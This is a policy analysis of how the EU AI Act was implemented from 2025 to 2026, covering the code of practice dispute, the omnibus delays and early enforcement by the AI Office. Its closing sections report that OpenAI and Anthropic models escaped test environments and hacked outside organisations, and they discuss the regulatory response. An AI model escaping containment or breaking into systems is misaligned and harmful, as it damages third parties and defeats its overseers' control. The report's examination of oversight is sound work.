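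On 18 July, Meta's Chief Global Affairs Officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the code. He said that it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and warned that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Kroet quotes these statements in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, which contains no reply from the Commission.

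This objection is legally weak, because a voluntary document cannot add duties to a law. It is stronger in practice, because companies that don't sign the code can expect extra questions. Kaplan's criticism is also compatible with the negotiators', since a code can demand too much detail about some risks and too little attention to others. Meta's main competitors were less troubled by the code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Google committed to signing even though its executive Kent Walker said the code risked slowing down AI in Europe.

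### The call for a two-year pause

European companies wanted a delay as well as a different code. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for "a two-year 'clock-stop'" on some of the Act's obligations, including those for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* quotes their complaint that "unclear, overlapping" rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The signatories included Airbus and the French model developer Mistral AI. Some governments also wanted a delay. Poland had raised the idea at a Council meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years.

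Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, ruled out any pause the next day: "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". The IAPP reports that he left open a later start for the code itself, perhaps at the end of the year. Opponents of a delay were also lobbying, and the digital rights group epicenter.works published an open letter to Virkkunen and the heads of government, *Keep AI Act Implementation on track*. McNamara thought a short delay was acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed.

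The executives' case was stronger for high-risk systems than for models. They argued that companies could not prepare without practical standards and guidance, and the Union later agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models could also complain about the timing, because the code had been due in May and appeared only 23 days before their duties began. But the Commission could not fine them for another year, and they had two years to bring models already on the market into compliance. A two-year delay would have left the most capable new models without binding duties until August 2027.

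The demand returned in September, when Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, said that the Commission should consider a pause. This time a DG CNECT official replied. Yvo Volman, the department's director for data, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that "there is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." Kroet also reports in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that Volman said the coming digital omnibus would not completely overhaul the Act. Volman's wording was more careful than Regnier's, because "overall" left room for the partial delay that the Commission proposed two months later.

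### What Viola said in 2025

Viola seems to have made no public reply to either side in the dispute over the code. On 25 June 2025, Viola wrote to the member states' deputy ambassadors to the EU about the national authorities that enforce most of the Act. Viola reminded them that member states had until 2 August to name these authorities, report on the authorities' funding and staff, and give notice of national rules on penalties. In the letter, published as the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Viola called contact points and regimes for fines "an important step towards legal certainty for the market".

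The executives, writing eight days later, also wanted legal certainty but hoped to get it by waiting. In his letter, Viola assumed that the timetable would hold, but in the annex he more realistically asked any government that had not yet passed the necessary law to list the remaining steps and give an expected date. The request for staffing reports also points to a gap that Novelli and colleagues had noticed. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and expertise but sets no equivalent standard for the AI Office.

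By the autumn Viola was talking about simpler rules and more investment. On 30 September he discussed simplifying digital law with AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Brussels (AmCham EU, *Shaping the future of Europe's digital landscape*, 2025). A Microsoft executive chaired the conversation. Two days later, at a media industry event in the European Parliament, Viola said, "Rules are not enough: public and private must team up because investments are needed." Eunews' *Media and AI, Viola (DG Connect): “Rules are not enough”* (2025) reports that he still wanted to press ahead with implementing the AI Act and worried about member states going their own way with national laws.

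Viola's main concern at the event was that Europe had underestimated what the early web would do to professional journalism and might repeat the mistake with AI. Viola's remedy was to train European models and invest in "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. Europe had to "play the game and not just be the referee", Viola said. This ambition is awkward for a department that supervises OpenAI and Google as well as Mistral, because the more public money it puts behind European models, the harder it will be to convince an American company that a fine has nothing to do with helping its competitors.

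## Simplification, delayed deadlines and first enforcement, November 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The proposal, called the AI omnibus, was part of a wider digital omnibus that also dealt with data and cybersecurity law. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules by 16 months, drop the duty on companies to train their staff in AI, and give its AI Office oversight of some AI systems.

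The 16 months were an upper limit. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the Commission could have started the rules earlier if it found that companies had adequate tools for complying. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

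The final dates below come from the published law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The date first proposed for marking AI-generated content comes from Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
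| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

### What the omnibus changed

In the preamble to the omnibus, lawmakers blame the delay on missing technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Both problems were real. Companies cannot test their software against unfinished standards, and Viola had pressed governments about their authorities in June 2025.

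The delay is longer for many products than the table suggests. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. The omnibus makes clear that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to new customers for years without complying. This rewards companies for launching early and then avoiding significant design changes.

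The omnibus also moves machinery into the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, that the Act covers only through sectoral laws. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for AI into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay directly under the Act, but where the rules for a product already protect people as well as the Act does, the Commission can now lift the duplicate requirement. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

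Some companies' products will no longer be high-risk. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people.

Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Commission had wanted to abolish, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. The 50-person company in the consultants' 2021 cost estimate would now qualify for both, but its savings would depend on forms and guidance the Commission has yet to produce.

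### General-purpose models

The omnibus did not delay the duties for makers of general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55, which contain those duties and the compute threshold, are unchanged. The executives who asked in 2025 for a two-year pause got most of it for high-risk systems.

Lawmakers removed the Commission's power to give the code of practice general validity across the Union through an implementing act. They reasoned that a code has "limited legal effect" and does not need such approval. The Commission must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result.

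The larger change is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same corporate group develops both the system and its underlying model, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA. For these systems, it can inspect premises, accept binding commitments from a company and impose fines.

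This gives some support to Viola's 2024 argument for housing the office beside the teams that enforce the DSA. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so OpenAI answers to both teams. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which reduces the advantage of sharing a building. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, found that the main remaining gap was institutional and recommended that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

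### Viola's defence of simplification

Viola defended the omnibus in May 2026, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. In *Q&A*, his interviewer, Puggioni (2026), suggested that such packages might create more uncertainty than they remove. Viola replied that companies currently worried less about the cost of following rules than about "unclear interpretations by different authorities". He also said that he wanted to make compliance "a strength, not a burden", and that simplification was not enough without more investment.

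Giving the AI Office sole responsibility for some systems is a sensible remedy if the problem is that authorities interpret the same law differently. It does not help a start-up that builds recruitment software on someone else's model, because national authorities will still supervise the start-up. The omnibus also left companies unsure for eight months whether the August 2026 deadline would hold, and manufacturers must now wait until 2027 to learn which overlapping requirements the Commission will remove.

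Viola also said that the changes could save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029. In his answer, he attributed this saving to a single system for reporting incidents, through which a company would submit information only once. Puggioni's introduction attributes it to harmonised rules and lighter administration in general. The figure is not an estimate of what companies would save from the changes to the AI Act under either reading. Linklaters describes the reporting system as a separate proposal, meant to combine procedures under data protection and cybersecurity laws.

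Viola said the AI omnibus would benefit small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones. He called it "crucial" that companies making products that contain AI could now use regulatory sandboxes and test their systems in real conditions. The final law keeps the wider testing but leaves the decision to each member state for machinery, cars and aircraft.

The delay itself does not favour Europeans. An American company that sells recruitment software in Europe gets the same 16 months as a start-up in Munich. But the largest American developers got no delay to the duties that concern them most, so the omnibus was not a gift to them.

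Postponement also fits poorly with the case Sioli and Viola made in 2021, when they expected compliance to win customers. If a CE mark is an advantage for an unknown start-up, delaying the rules behind it also delays that advantage. In 2026 Viola emphasised speed, telling Puggioni that anything that shortened the time to market could make or break a company. Both arguments may be true of different companies, but the Commission has not shown which effect is larger.

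### Too much delay or too little reform

In February 2026 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called the postponement necessary but thought the Commission's other changes too small. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) objected that the Commission had bundled the delay with a "modest set of substantive amendments". The association asked lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and reform the Act separately, because makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software faced overlapping assessments.

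Lawmakers kept the two parts of the law together. Machinery makers still got the move to sectoral rules, while medical technology companies got only the possibility of later exemptions. Splitting the law would probably have meant a second round of negotiations and a longer wait for clarity, although DIGITALEUROPE was right that haste would leave questions open.

The civil society organisation The Good Lobby criticised the adopted law from the opposite side, arguing that "a delay is not a solution" and that the omnibus might have complicated matters further. The best evidence for calling the omnibus a rollback is its exemption for products already on the market, since some people will never get the protection from those products that the Act promised them. The narrower definition of a safety component also supports that description. But the omnibus weakened the Act in several places without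 dismantling it, since lawmakers kept most of the requirements for high-risk systems, banned AI that produces non-consensual intimate images and gave the AI Office more to supervise.

### The statement in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Viola delivered a statement there on behalf of the EU and its member states, published as the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The statement gives their agreed position, so its wording is not evidence of Viola's personal views.

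The statement describes frontier AI as reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". It warns that AI can help attackers probe power grids for weaknesses, and that generative AI threatens to replace the artists and journalists whose work it is based on. The EU wanted international cooperation to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which developers pursue technical advances whatever the consequences.

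Much of the statement is about evidence. The EU argued that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one, and that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. It therefore supported a new UN scientific panel and insisted that the panel be independent. The EU admitted near the end of the statement that "we do not know everything".

This standard is demanding for the EU's own policy, because the Commission's estimate of how many systems would be high-risk was a projection and competitive pressure was one reason for the omnibus. The statement also repeats the argument that there can be no adoption without trust, again without evidence of how much a law raises adoption.

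In the statement, the EU described the Act too narrowly when it told the other governments that its legislation "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable". The Act also sets duties for ordinary chatbots and for general-purpose models without systemic risk.

The day after the meeting, the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the omnibus. Its 16-month delay covers uses such as recruitment and left the rules for frontier models on schedule, so it is compatible with the warning about progress within weeks. It was unclear whether the Commission could enforce the frontier-model rules quickly enough.

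### New powers and a small staff

For the first year of the general-purpose rules, the AI Office could only engage informally with developers. During that year it collected information and held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). From 2 August 2026 the office could compel developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts it.

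The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who pointed out that a company can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. That helps a small regulator, because it can punish obstruction without first proving that a model is unsafe.

The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Viola had warned in 2024 that developers might become less willing to share their models, and this episode suggests his concern was reasonable.

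The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that providers must address, alongside the four risks that the code of practice requires every signatory to assess. The list may partly reassure the negotiators who complained about the draft code in 2025, although its effect depends on what the office asks companies to do about those threats.

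The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By early October the AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises. On 28 August De Biase (2026) reported in *L'AI Office si rafforza* that the office had a call open for 40 people, including technical experts, lawyers and researchers who study how models affect society.

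Forty recruits would make a noticeable difference to an office this small, but they cannot help with an investigation until they start work. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the omnibus that the Commission should give the office adequate money and staff, including enough permanent experts. This partly answers the complaint by Novelli and colleagues that the original Act set no such standard, but lawmakers gave no figure and left the matter to the EU's budget negotiations.

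### The agents that left the laboratory

The AI Office's first serious case began before the office had any power to compel companies to act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was talking to both companies.

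The first reported formal step came about five weeks after the enforcement powers began. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It did not name them. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

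At the Commission's daily briefing two days later, a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents. Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson who had ruled out a pause the year before, said providers should "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

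In October Virkkunen disclosed in Dublin that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. The informal dialogue that the Commission favours had thus not been enough in this case.

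### Whether the Act covers a test

The incidents exposed a problem with the Act's scope. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether it covers models that escape from a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested this.

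Much depends on which model escaped and when its developer released it. If the model was already on the market, an exemption for testing before release should not protect the company. If the company released it afterwards, the Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks from developing a model as well as from using it. An assessment that left out an escape during testing would look inadequate. The company's defence is strongest for a model it never released, because the Act's duties are tied to the EU market.

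People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and the Commission seems to be considering this argument. The companies could also object that the break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. That objection would be weaker if the Commission showed that the same faults in their assessments had continued after that date.

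AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's general answer that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. This is a good answer for models that people in Europe can use, but the size of the fine is irrelevant for an experimental model inside a laboratory if the exemption applies.

### The pace of enforcement

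Axel Voss, the German MEP who had questioned the Commission's estimates in 2022, was among the critics. According to Uuk, he said in the autumn that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than an opposition politician's.

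The Commission had no power to demand documents in July, and its first reported requests came five weeks after its powers began, which is not slow for a regulator. But more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, it had still not opened formal proceedings. The AI Office has about 40 safety specialists. They have to understand incidents that the companies' own engineers did not foresee, and they depend on those companies for most of the evidence.

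The risk of US tariffs gives the Commission another reason for caution. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, The Next Web reports. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would carry the same risk, which is the situation in Bruegel's model. The Commission still questioned both companies after the threat, but requests for information carry far less risk than a fine.

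On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".
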